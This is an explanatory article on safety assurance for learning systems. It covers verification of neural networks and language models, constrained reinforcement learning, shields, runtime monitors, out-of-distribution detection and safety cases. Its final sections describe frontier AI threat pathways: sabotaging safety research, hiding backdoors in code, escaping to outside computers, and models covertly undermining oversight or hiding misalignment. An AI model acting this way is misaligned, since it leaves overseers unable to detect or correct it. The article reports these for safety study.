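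The changes were tiny, though. According to the researchers, even somewhat larger changes, of 0.001 to 0.002, are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest real change of token. Their results for several layers together also rely on an error estimate from samples, plus a safety margin. They searched 450 cases for counterexamples and found none, but this is testing rather than proof. They certified 41% of cases on a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, taking about 45 minutes per sample.

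Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, cover real changes of wording by drawing, for each word in a sentence, the smallest convex shape around the numbers that represent the word and its synonyms. This avoids listing every combination, which would mean almost 10^14 sentences for 20 words with five options each. Verifiers cannot yet carry these shapes through a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff check one layer at a time. They also found that 21% of single-word synonym swaps change the next token GPT-2 predicts, so in those cases no verifier could prove that the prediction stays the same.

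Other approaches make the problem smaller. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) extracts the part of a transformer that performs one task and turns claims about it into conditions a solver can check. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) examines models that read text through a running summary instead of attention. In the base setting, simple intervals could certify 38.5–59% of documents against synonym changes. In Mamba, one such type of model, the bounds tolerated larger changes to distant tokens than to recent ones.

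The largest models with exact guarantees are in *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025). It covers all the answers a language model might give to a single prompt, whereas most verifiers cover many inputs with one output for each. BEAVER builds a tree of possible answers, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and applies a fixed rule to each finished answer.

Suppose the rule is that the answer must not reveal a particular email address. Partway through the check, finished answers that follow the rule have a total probability of 0.62, those that break it have 0.05, and unfinished answers have the remaining 0.33. The probability of an acceptable answer must be between 0.62 and 0.95, so if the developer requires 0.99, the prompt has already failed. Proving a prompt safe at that level would mean checking answers that account for nearly all of the probability, which is spread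 over an enormous number of possibilities when answers are long.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic language. BEAVER found up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. The researchers also drew prompts at random from a collection of adversarial contexts and concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the contexts were risky for every model and task.

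A proof that covers every ten-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens must account for about 10^47 prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier which can only query the model would, in the worst case, have to try every one. To avoid this, a verifier needs a compact description of the prompts, such as a grammar, and a way to use the model's structure.

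### Having something to prove

Better algorithms and more memory can make large networks easier to verify, but researchers must still decide what to prove. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) calls precise, consistent and complete requirements a prerequisite for verification. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) deliberately uses "properties" instead of "specifications" for what current methods train for or verify. The competition's most common property, that small pixel changes don't alter a label, is easy to write down but covers only a small part of what makes a vehicle safe.

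Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. BEAVER's guarantees therefore apply only to the rule the user supplies. If the rule is an exact search for an email address, BEAVER bounds how often the model's output contains one. If the rule is another neural network that judges whether text is toxic, BEAVER bounds how often that network would object, rightly or wrongly.

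The two obstacles can occur separately. A verifier may easily handle a small pedestrian detector, but there is still no formula that defines a pedestrian. A model with 70 billion parameters is too large for the methods used to prove properties of ACAS Xu, yet BEAVER can bound how likely the model is to reveal a given email address in response to one prompt. Developers face both obstacles when the requirement is "do not help anyone cause serious harm".

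## How can a system learn and act without breaking a safety rule?

Engineers can build a safety rule into a system's training, or put a checker between the trained network and the motors. Neither approach needs a proof about the network, so both can work with networks that are too large for a verifier. Both approaches still need a precise rule, and most checkers also need a model of how the system moves.

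### Training with a limit on cost

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a reward, a number that scores the results. Training adjusts the system's policy, its way of choosing actions, to increase the total reward.

A drone that earns reward only for reaching the end of the runway quickly might learn to cut across the grass. Constrained reinforcement learning therefore adds a second number, the cost, which counts unsafe events:

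maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d

The engineers choose the limit d. A common way to enforce it is a multiplier λ, which acts as a price on cost. *SGPC* (2026) gives the standard form, in which training looks for the policy that maximises

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d)

while it adjusts λ. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price, which rises when the cost is above d and falls, at most to zero, when it is below. Suppose the shortcut over the grass brings 10 points of reward and 2 units of cost. At λ = 3 it is worth 10 − 6 = 4 points, so the drone takes it. Once λ passes 5, the shortcut no longer pays. Researchers have since used the same formula to train language models, with harmful answers as the cost.

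The penalty weight λ tends to overshoot. It rises for as long as the drone crosses the grass too much, and by the time the drone stays off, λ may be so large that the drone hardly moves. Then λ falls until the drone cuts across the grass again. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a feedback loop, like a thermostat and a heater, and uses a controller from engineering that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. This reduced the swings in simulation, but use on real robots remains future work.

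A more basic problem is that the limit applies to an average. Suppose the drone may spend an average of at most 0.1 seconds per run more than 1.5 metres from the centreline. If it stays within that distance for 99 runs and spends ten seconds beyond it on the hundredth, the average is exactly 0.1 seconds and the policy meets the constraint. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) argues that average limits suit things like battery use or wear, where a little more on one day does no harm, but not collisions.

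Setting the cost limit d to zero, the obvious remedy, means that the multiplier λ can only rise, because cost is never negative. A starting value that is too low may leave the policy unsafe, and one that is too high makes it permanently overcautious. SB-TRPO removes the multiplier and instead requires each update to achieve a fixed share, 75% in the main experiments, of the largest cost reduction available in one step. The update can use any remaining freedom to raise the reward.

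Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven simulated robot tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. They set the cost limit to zero and trained every method for 20 million steps from each of five random starts. The table shows three of the methods on three tasks. The percentage is the share of episodes without a violation, and the number after it is the average reward, with unsafe episodes counted as zero.

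| Method | Car driving in circles | Car reaching goals among hazards | Hopping robot with a speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 99%; 7.5 | 66%; 1.4 | 100%; 860 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, which uses a multiplier | 86%; 7.5 | 45%; 1.2 | 58%; 510 |
| CPO, which tries to keep every update within the limit | 99%; 0.96 | 82%; −0.73 | 100%; 880 |

In the goal task, CPO was the safest of the three, but its negative reward means the car mostly failed at its job. SB-TRPO got more done but broke the rule in a third of episodes. None of the 11 methods came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. When the researchers allowed a little cost by raising the limit to 15, the other methods became clearly less safe on the easier tasks and earned hardly any more reward.

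Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards in operation, and assume that training takes place in simulation, where a crash does no damage. This assumption matters because *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that standard constrained methods repeatedly broke their limit early in training, and still broke it after the policy had settled. Such methods are therefore a poor choice for a robot that has to learn among people.

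### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield is a checker, derived from a formal rule, that prevents a system from taking unsafe actions. In an example from *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the rule is "always not collide", and when the network chooses an action that would break it, the shield substitutes "turn right".

Looking one step ahead is often not enough, since a car that is heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, therefore work out in advance which situations are already lost:

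1. Engineers write the rule in temporal logic, and software translates it into a small machine that keeps track of whether the system has obeyed it so far.
2. They add a simplified model of the environment, which lists everything that could happen after each action.
3. The software combines the two into a game. The system picks an action, and the environment picks any outcome the model allows, including the worst.
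4. The software finds every state from which the system can obey the rule forever. The shield then permits only actions that are certain to lead to one of these states.

One example is a water tank that must never run dry or overflow. Once its inflow valve is switched, it must stay in position for three time steps. Suppose the level can drop by up to one litre per step while the valve is closed. With three litres left, the shield blocks closing the valve, even though the level might hold steady, because the tank could be empty before the valve can open again. With four litres left, closing the valve is safe.

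The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the learner choose and replace the action only if it is unsafe. Both methods work during and after training, so the system can learn without crashing.

Alshiekh and colleagues tried this on a simulated car that learns to drive around a block. The software took two seconds to compute the shield. The unshielded car was still hitting walls at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and also learned faster. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield made sure the submarine surfaced before its oxygen ran out, and the system played just as well as without it. The researchers acknowledge a DARPA grant, but they published in August 2017, before work on Assured Autonomy had begun.

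These worlds are small, and the guarantee depends on the model being right. The shield only has to work where the model is right, so the software counts any event the model excludes as a win for the system. For example, if a leak drains the tank by two litres per step, the tank can run dry while the shield works as designed. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but they consider it unavoidable because nobody can say which actions are safe without knowing something about what the actions do.

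A strict shield also works poorly when actions have random outcomes. On ice, nearly every action has a tiny probability of ending in a crash, so the shield might forbid them all. Probabilistic shields permit actions whose risk stays below a threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that calculates the risk of every action in every state and hides the risky ones from the learner throughout training. In one test, a simulated robot has to reach a goal along a slippery path next to lava, and the threshold, set at either 1% or 0.1%, determines how far from the lava it has to stay.

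But small risks can add up. A robot that takes 100 independent risks of 1% has a 63% chance of at least one accident (1 − 0.99^100). *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises an earlier probabilistic shield because it had no guarantee for the policy as a whole and could break the rule in practice.

When rules change, shields have a practical advantage over methods that build the rule into training, because a system trained that way must be retrained for every new rule. *Follow the STARs* (2025) points out that a shield treats the trained policy as a black box, so engineers can put a new shield around the same network. Rule-enforcing guards for AI agents work similarly.

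### Slowing down before a wall

The shields above work with a list of separate states, but distance and speed vary continuously. Engineers can handle them with a barrier function, a number h that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger. In each step, h may shrink by no more than a fixed fraction γ:

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now)

Take a vehicle that is 10 metres from a wall. Let h be the distance to the wall and γ = 0.2, so each step may use up at most 20% of the remaining distance. The learned controller keeps asking to move 5 metres, and a filter cuts the request down to what the rule allows:

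| Step | Distance before | Requested | Allowed | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m | 5 m | 2 m | 8 m |
| 2 | 8 m | 5 m | 1.6 m | 6.4 m |
| 3 | 6.4 m | 5 m | 1.28 m | 5.12 m |
| 10 | 1.34 m | 5 m | 0.27 m | 1.07 m |

After n steps the distance is 10 × 0.8^n metres, which never reaches zero. If the controller had commanded a move of 1 metre at the start, the filter would have passed the command on unchanged. While the function in this example determines at each step which commands reach the wheels, the UK programme's Security node searched for a related object, the barrier certificate, to prove that a finished system stays safe.

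The calculation assumes that the distance sensor is right. If the sensor reads half a metre too much, the vehicle uses up 20% of the overstated distance in each step and hits the wall on the fourteenth. A vehicle with an accurate sensor that slides an extra 10 centimetres in every step would hit it on the same step, because 20% of half a metre is 10 centimetres. If engineers know how large the sensor error can get, they can subtract that maximum from every reading, which makes the vehicle stop a little early. This is harder when the sensor is a camera with a neural network, whose largest possible error is usually unknown.

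The example also assumes that the vehicle can shorten its next step freely, which a real car cannot do because of its momentum. A car that travels at 10 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. At 10 metres from the wall it has no margin left, so a better choice for h is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. On a wet road that halves the braking force, the car would need 20 metres, and a filter designed for dry roads would brake too late. Finally, the example assumes that the wall stays still. A pedestrian who steps out 3 metres ahead can make h negative at once, and the rule provides no protection after that.

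### A simple controller in reserve

Another option is to let a second controller take over. In the Simplex design, which engineers have long used in avionics, an untrusted controller runs the system most of the time, and a monitor checks at regular intervals whether the system is getting close to danger. If it is, the monitor switches control to a simple backup that engineers have verified. The untrusted controller can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the monitor and the backup are correct.

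*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) introduced a programming language for such systems, partly funded by Assured Autonomy. Its monitor checks whether a drone could leave the safe region within the next two checking intervals, whatever commands it received. If the drone flies at up to 4 metres per second and the monitor checks every half second, the drone can cover 4 metres in two intervals. If we ignore momentum, the backup has to take over when an obstacle is closer than that. Because the check covers every possible command, it doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller works. Earlier versions of Simplex often had no safe way to return control to that controller, but SOTER returns it once the drone is well clear of danger.

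On a short test route, the untrusted controller took 10 seconds but could collide with obstacles. The backup controller took 24 seconds on its own, and the two combined took 14 seconds.

The researchers also had a simulated drone patrol a small city for 104 hours, covering about 1,500 kilometres. The untrusted controller was in control for more than 96% of the time, and the backup took over 109 times to avert a possible failure. The drone still crashed 34 times, roughly once every three hours. Before each crash, the monitor had signalled the switch to the backup, but the computer did not run it in time. Desai and colleagues believe that an operating system with guaranteed timing would prevent these crashes. Their safety proof is correct as long as the backup starts on schedule, as it assumes.

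The city was also easy to fly in, because there was no wind and the drone knew the positions of the fixed obstacles in advance. The monitor relied on accurate estimates of the drone's position.

The choice of how far ahead the monitor looks is a compromise between safety and freedom of movement. In *SOTER on ROS* (2020), a version for a widely used robot operating system, a longer look-ahead made the monitor hand over control earlier, which kept the drone further from the walls. With a very long look-ahead, a drone might never fly through a doorway.

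The design also needs a backup that is always safe, and what counts as safe depends on the vehicle. In DARPA's taxiing demonstration, the aircraft could stop when something obscured its camera. A drone in the air has to land, so SOTER also monitors the battery and starts a landing while enough charge remains to land from the drone's maximum height. For a car in the fast lane of a motorway, stopping may be more dangerous than driving on.

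### Noticing unfamiliar inputs

A monitor that relies on a neural network for its position estimate must also detect when that estimate is likely to be wrong. One warning sign is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything in the training data. Conformal prediction is a way to set an alarm for such inputs with a known rate of false alarms.

The method needs a score for how unfamiliar an input is. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, train a second network to compress and reconstruct camera images. It reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as the score.

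Next, engineers calculate the score for some familiar images that were not in the training set, the calibration set. Suppose there are 99 of them. For a new image,

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / 100

where the 1 stands for the new image itself. If the new score is above all the others, p = 1/100. When the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, each of the 100 is equally likely to have the highest score (ignoring ties), so this happens by chance only 1% of the time. An alarm at p ≤ 0.01 therefore has a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cai and Koutsoukos leave the new image out of the count, which makes very little difference with the 2,040 calibration images in their main experiment.

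A rate of 1% sounds low, but a camera that takes ten pictures a second would set off a false alarm about once every ten seconds. A drone that stopped each time would hardly get anywhere. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore combine several p-values before raising an alarm. In a simplified version of their formula, each p-value contributes a factor of

1 / (2√p)

An ordinary value of p = 0.5 gives 0.71, and a strange one of p = 0.01 gives 5. Multiplying the results for one strange value and nine ordinary ones gives 5 × 0.71⁹ ≈ 0.2, which is no cause for alarm. Ten strange values in a row give 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million.

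This reasoning requires the new image and the calibration images to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Successive video frames are not exchangeable, because each looks much like the one before. In one of the familiar test runs, the network reconstructed a speed limit sign badly, and the p-values stayed low until the car had passed it. False alarms can therefore come in bursts. Cai and Koutsoukos tried two remedies. One generates several variations of a single frame and combines their p-values. The other uses a short window of recent frames, but the guarantee then no longer strictly holds.

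The false-alarm rate also rises if familiar conditions drift, for example when engineers calibrate the monitor in June and use it in November. Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee limits only false alarms. How many unfamiliar inputs the monitor misses depends on how well the strangeness score separates them from familiar ones.

### Rain and painted lines

Cai and Koutsoukos of Vanderbilt tested their monitor on a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. DARPA paid for part of the work, probably through Assured Autonomy, in which Vanderbilt took part. The car approaches a stationary vehicle at 90 to 100 kilometres per hour from about 100 metres away. A neural network estimates the distance from camera images, and a second network, trained by reinforcement learning, applies the brakes. The training images contained only light rain, between 0 and 20 on the simulator's scale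 of 100.

In light rain, the distance estimates were off by about half a metre on average. In one run with heavier rain, the error grew to almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

The researchers simulated 200 runs, 108 with familiar weather and 92 in which the rain went beyond the training range. At several settings, the monitor had no false alarms and no misses. At those settings, it raised the alarm between 0.7 and 1 second after the rain crossed the threshold, during which a car at full speed travels 18 to 27 metres.

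This is a very good result, but it comes from a small number of runs. By the statistical rule from the taxiing tests, 92 runs without a miss give 95% confidence only that the monitor misses fewer than about one in 31. The researchers also used a search to choose the alarm settings and mention no separate set of runs for that search, so the perfect scores may be somewhat optimistic.

In a second experiment, attackers painted black lines on the road to steer a self-driving car off course. The monitor flagged all 105 attacked runs, although it had not been trained on such lines. Only 69 of those runs ended in a crash. In the other 36, the car handled the unfamiliar input, but the monitor could not distinguish these runs from the crashes. The attackers did not also try to fool the monitor, a case Cai and Koutsoukos leave for future research.

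### Predicting danger instead of strangeness

In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) argue that a monitor should check for danger directly rather than for unfamiliar behaviour. They trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Many of the resulting movements were very unlike those in training, yet the network often kept the pole upright. In those cases, a monitor that stopped the cart whenever its movement was unfamiliar would have stopped it needlessly.

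Their monitor predicts where a vehicle will be over the next five time steps and calculates its smallest safety margin, much as VerifAI scores a simulated run. Since predictions can be wrong, it subtracts an allowance for error and raises an alarm if the result is negative. Ordinary conformal prediction would set this allowance once, from calibration data. Lin and colleagues use an adaptive version that keeps correcting it:

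δ(next) = δ(now) + 0.005 × (0.1 − e)

Here e is 1 if the last prediction error exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise, and a smaller δ means a larger allowance. Each error above the allowance lowers δ by 0.0045 and each error within it raises δ by 0.0005, so nine errors within the allowance balance one above it. Over a long period, errors therefore exceed the allowance about 10% of the time, however much conditions change.

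The guarantee is useful only over a long period. With these settings, the theory guarantees that the failure rate over T steps is within 181/T of the target, or within one percentage point after 18,100 steps. The simulated runs in one of the two experiments lasted at most 200 steps. At 200 steps the bound is about 90 percentage points, which guarantees practically nothing about any single run. A vehicle can also meet a long-run average and still have all its failures on the same sharp corner. An average limit on cost has the same weakness.

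In that experiment, a simulated model car used 21 lidar rays to drive through a corridor 1.5 metres wide. The researchers removed five of the rays and compared three versions of the monitor. Recall is the share of dangerous moments that a monitor warned about, and precision is the share of its alarms that were justified.

| Monitor | Recall | Precision | Average warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 0.56 | 0.85 | 3.1 steps |
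| Adaptive version | 0.56 | 0.92 | 3.1 steps |
| Adaptive version, with predictor retrained on the new conditions | 0.94 | 0.76 | 4.8 steps |

Recall improved greatly in this test, entirely because of retraining. The adaptive allowance, which provides the guarantee, did not raise recall here, but it did help in other tests. When the researchers added strong noise to the lidar instead, the allowance alone raised recall from 0.90 to 0.96.

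Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor always has the car's exact position and a perfect map. In the experiment, the missing lidar rays impair the controller but not the monitor. A real car that lost a quarter of its lidar rays might also calculate its position incorrectly, and the monitor would then make its predictions from the wrong starting point.

A monitor that retrains in service also has no fixed version for a regulator to approve. The UK programme funded RAILS, a project on this problem. According to the Responsible Technology Institute's *Funding received for long-term autonomous systems project*, the project aimed to develop an assurance case for systems that keep learning after deployment.

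## How is evidence turned into an argument that a system is safe?

A proof about a network, a shield that restricts its actions and a monitor that detects unfamiliar images each support only part of the claim that a system is safe. Engineers combine such evidence into a structured argument called a safety case. Some frontier AI developers now write similar documents about their models, and outside reviewers have identified weak steps in the reasoning of several of Anthropic's.

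### A pedestrian detector on a campus

Imagine a driverless shuttle that carries students around a campus in daylight at up to 20 kilometres per hour. A neural network looks for pedestrians in its camera images. If the shuttle takes half a second to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it stops within about 6.6 metres. A small safety case for the detector could look like this, with invented test results:

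```
CLAIM 1  The detector sees pedestrians early enough for the shuttle to stop.
         Context: campus roads, daylight, at most 20 km/h

   CLAIM 2  Seeing a pedestrian 12 m away is early enough.
            Evidence: brake tests, stopping distance 6.6 m

   CLAIM 3  The detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians at 12 m.
            Evidence: 3,000 test encounters, none missed
            Assumption: the tests resemble encounters on campus

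   CLAIM 4  The shuttle stops if it leaves the stated conditions.
            Evidence: tests of a runtime monitor in fog and at dusk
```

Claim 1 is the top claim, and the three sub-claims should together make it true. A reader can start at the top and ask why they should believe each claim until they reach a piece of evidence or an assumption.

A defeater is a fact that would undermine the argument. Suppose a student steps out between parked cars 4 metres ahead. The shuttle may be unable to stop even if all three sub-claims are true, so they don't establish the top claim. If the engineers had also used the 3,000 encounters to tune the detector, the evidence for Claim 3 would be much weaker. And if they recorded all the encounters in June, winter coats and umbrellas could make the assumption false.

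Engineers often change the system after finding a defeater. If the shuttle slows to 14 kilometres per hour beside parked cars, it can stop in 3.8 metres, and the engineers can add this speed limit to the safety case.

Someone still has to decide how safe the shuttle must be. If 200 people a day cross in front of it, a miss rate just under 1 in 1,000 allows a miss about every five days. That is unacceptable unless something else, such as a lidar that stops the shuttle for any obstacle, catches nearly all of the misses.

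### From oil platforms to York

British regulators made the safety case well known. The operator, who knows the plant best, has to argue that it is safe, and the regulator judges the argument. The nuclear industry already worked in a similar way when an explosion on the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The public inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended that every operator submit a safety case for its platforms, and regulations followed in 1992.

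Early safety cases were often long documents whose reasoning was hard to find. In the 1990s Tim Kelly and others at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation, which represents claims as rectangles, evidence as circles and assumptions as ovals, with arrows between them. The London consultancy Adelard developed a similar notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. An engineer could draw the shuttle's safety case in either notation. Both are much older than DARPA's Assured Autonomy and the UK's TAS programme.

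York also became the main centre for applying safety cases to systems that learn. Its Assuring Autonomy International Programme, later the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, started in 2018 as a partnership with the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity. The charity's funding came before the UK government's £33 million, and some of the same people worked on both programmes. Radu Calinescu and Ibrahim Habli both co-wrote York's guidance on machine learning. Calinescu led the TAS node on resilience, and Habli led one of the TAS grants on responsibility.

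### York's guidance for learned components

The guidance, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS), appeared in 2021. It divides the work into six stages, each with a template for the matching part of the safety case:

| Stage | What engineers would have to show for the shuttle |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | What the detector must do for the whole shuttle to be safe, such as seeing pedestrians at 12 metres |
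| 2. Safety requirements | How this translates into measurable targets, such as a maximum miss rate in any daylight and for any posture |
| 3. Data | That the images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, with enough children and wheelchair users |
| 4. Model learning | Why they chose this network and training method, and how it did in the developers' own tests |
| 5. Verification | That it meets the targets on data the developers have not used, or by formal proof where possible |
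| 6. Deployment | That it still works on the shuttle's own camera and computer, and that the shuttle can tolerate its errors |

Engineers return to an earlier stage when a later one fails. For example, if verification shows that the detector misses people with umbrellas, the engineers may need new data or a requirement that mentions umbrellas.

AMLAS traces each requirement to the data, the training choices and the test results. This partly restores the link between requirements and trained networks that the FAA described as broken. It gives reviewers more to check, but it does not explain why the network behaves as it does.

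A shuttle can be dangerous even when its detector meets every target. In 2022 York therefore published eight-stage guidance for whole systems, *Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments* (SACE). Engineers begin by describing where the shuttle will operate and what it may do there. They identify hazardous scenarios, such as a crowd after a concert, and define a way of operating that keeps the shuttle safe in them. From this they derive safety requirements and then a design that meets them. The next two stages deal with failures inside the shuttle and with situations outside its intended conditions, such as sudden fog. In the last stage the engineers verify the complete system. Within SACE, AMLAS covers the learned components.

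In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Markus Borg and colleagues in Sweden applied York's AMLAS guidance to almost the same problem, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians in a simulator. They published the complete safety case along with the software. They had to keep the operational design domain minimal, and they found that AMLAS and the automotive standard they used with it give only high-level guidance, so engineers must work out the details for each system. This shows that researchers outside York can follow the method from beginning to end, but not that a safety case written this way prevents accidents.

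Most information about wider use comes from the centre and its funder. *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review*, from Lloyd's Register Foundation, reports an investment of over £5.5 million in 26 demonstrator projects, an average of just over £200,000 each, in areas including shipping, space and healthcare. The foundation calls the examples "instrumental" in helping organisations make evidence-based decisions. It doesn't say how many of those organisations still use the guidance, and it has an interest in a favourable account.

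### Cases that change with operating data

The shuttle's case assumes that the tests resemble real encounters, but a change in conditions, such as fog, can make that assumption false. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Habli proposed in 2015 that a safety case should keep checking its own assumptions after the system enters service. Denney and Pai then worked on Assured Autonomy, a DARPA programme that sought this kind of "dynamic assurance". This is a documented link from York to DARPA's programme.

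A computer can't re-evaluate a safety case that is only a diagram. The team led by Collins Aerospace worked on machine-checkable assurance cases, based on formal contracts between components, that cover behaviour both at design time and in operation. For example, the detector's contract might guarantee that it finds pedestrians at 12 metres, provided that the camera delivers ten images a second. If someone installs a camera that delivers five, software can report that Claim 3 is no longer supported.

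Denney, Pai and their colleague Erfan Asaadi also expressed assurance as a number for the taxiing drone. Their measure is the probability that the system has some property, such as staying close to the centreline, and it changes as new data arrive. The basic calculation is Bayes' rule. Suppose the shuttle starts the day with a 95% probability that conditions resemble those in the tests. Its monitor flags 5% of images in familiar conditions and 60% in unfamiliar ones. After one flagged image, the probability is

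(0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.60) ≈ 0.61

and after a second flag it is about 0.12. The shuttle might slow down at the first value and stop at the second.

The example treats the two flags as independent, but successive video frames are not, so the real probability should fall more slowly. The calculation also considers only two possibilities, familiar and unfamiliar. It doesn't include the brakes, so the detector's case can keep its high score even if they have worn out.

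### Looking for reasons to be wrong

People writing a safety case usually want to finish it, so they can easily collect supporting evidence and stop there. To counter this, Robin Bloomfield of Adelard and City, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI proposed Assurance 2.0 in 2020. It requires people writing a safety case to actively search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and record how they dealt with each one. The argument is good enough when no credible new information would change the decision. DARPA funded some of the later work on tools through ARCOS, its programme on certifying software, rather than through Assured Autonomy.

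Assurance 2.0 also asks how well a piece of evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss is

(P(E|C) − P(E|not C)) / (P(E|C) + P(E|not C))

where P(E|C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E|not C) the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A result near 1 means strong support, and 0 means none.

Suppose a detector that works all year has a 95% chance of passing tests in June, and one that fails on winter coats has a 90% chance. We can score how strongly a pass supports the claim that the detector works all year by dividing the difference between these probabilities by their sum. The score is only 0.05/1.85, or about 0.03. If the engineers repeat the tests in January, and the good detector still has a 95% chance of passing but the bad one has only a 5% chance, the score is 0.90/1.00, or 0.9.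 Thousands more encounters in June would have made the first result look more impressive without solving the problem. The same weakness affects tests of language models that can recognise when someone is testing them.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Several groups proposed safety cases for frontier AI in 2024. Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli, David Krueger and Thomas Larsen, in *Safety Cases*, distinguished four reasons a developer could give for believing that a model will not cause a catastrophe:

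- **Inability.** The model could not do it even if it tried.
- **Control.** The model might be able to, but safeguards would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness.** The model could get past the safeguards but would not try.
- **Deference.** Other AI systems, which people have good reason to trust, judge the model to be safe.

The claim that a system is unable to cause harm is the easiest safety argument to support with tests, but also the first to fail as models become more capable. A developer who argues that a model cannot break into a power company's network needs a new argument once a later model can.

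The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body then called the AI Safety Institute, took up the method the same year. Its researchers and colleagues, including Arthur Goemans and Marie Buhl, published a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. The template starts with ways the model could cause harm, such as helping a novice write malicious software. For each one, the developer chooses test tasks that stand in for the real activity, defines how to run them and attaches the results. Any of these steps can leave a gap in the argument. For instance, a model may fail a test task because the testers gave it poor tools, not because it lacks the ability.

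The institute's researchers also helped write sketches of safety arguments, in which some of the evidence does not exist yet. One covers control, and another covers training a model through debates between AI systems. A sketch cannot justify releasing a system, but researchers can use it to identify which experiments or theorems are missing.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, published in March 2025 by Habli, Richard Hawkins and colleagues, is York's own contribution to frontier AI. It combines AMLAS and SACE with an argument about ethics. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The paper applies this argument to both narrow systems and frontier models, and requires it to address the context of use. A language model that summarises patient notes in a hospital, for example, needs an argument about the doctors who read the summaries as well as the model. This works well for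 the hospital, but a developer who sells one model to millions of customers does not know most of the contexts in which it will be used, and would have to argue about broad classes of use or rely on customers to write their own safety cases.

The frontier proposals draw mainly on older safety engineering. Clymer and colleagues came from AI safety research and used York's notation, while the institute's template uses Adelard's. Neither group came from the leadership of Assured Autonomy or TAS. Two later papers borrow more specific methods. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Carmen Cârlan and colleagues propose software that flags parts of a case for revision when a model or its use changes. This closely resembles DARPA's idea, but they credit methods from the self-driving car industry. In 2025, Stephen Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to the hacking template. They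 found it hard to quantify confidence, but trying improved the case.

### Anthropic's case for its 2026 models

Anthropic began publishing arguments of this kind in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for possible future obligations under the company's safety policy. They assessed models already in use and concluded that the risk of these models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was very low but "not fully negligible". For each route to catastrophe, Anthropic (2025) stated how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, its apparent goals and the company's ability to detect bad behaviour. The evidence was better at ruling out long, careful schemes than harmful one-off actions.

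The August 2026 version is far more detailed. Its section on misalignment covers two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2, and eight pathways to catastrophe. They include sabotaging safety research, hiding backdoors in code and escaping to outside computers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds the argument from eight main claims, several of them with numbered sub-claims. Five of the eight deal with three kinds of misalignment:

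| Kind of misalignment | Why Anthropic considers the risk low |
|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low (Claim 2), and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | It very probably does not exist (Claim 3), and safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain situations | Expected harm is low (Claim 4), and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe (Claim 5) |

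Claim 7 is that the eight pathways are sufficient, and Claim 8 is that nobody is likely to have planted misalignment deliberately. Most of this argument depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. If the models lack this ability, the fact that Anthropic has seen no severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none, but otherwise they could have hidden the signs.

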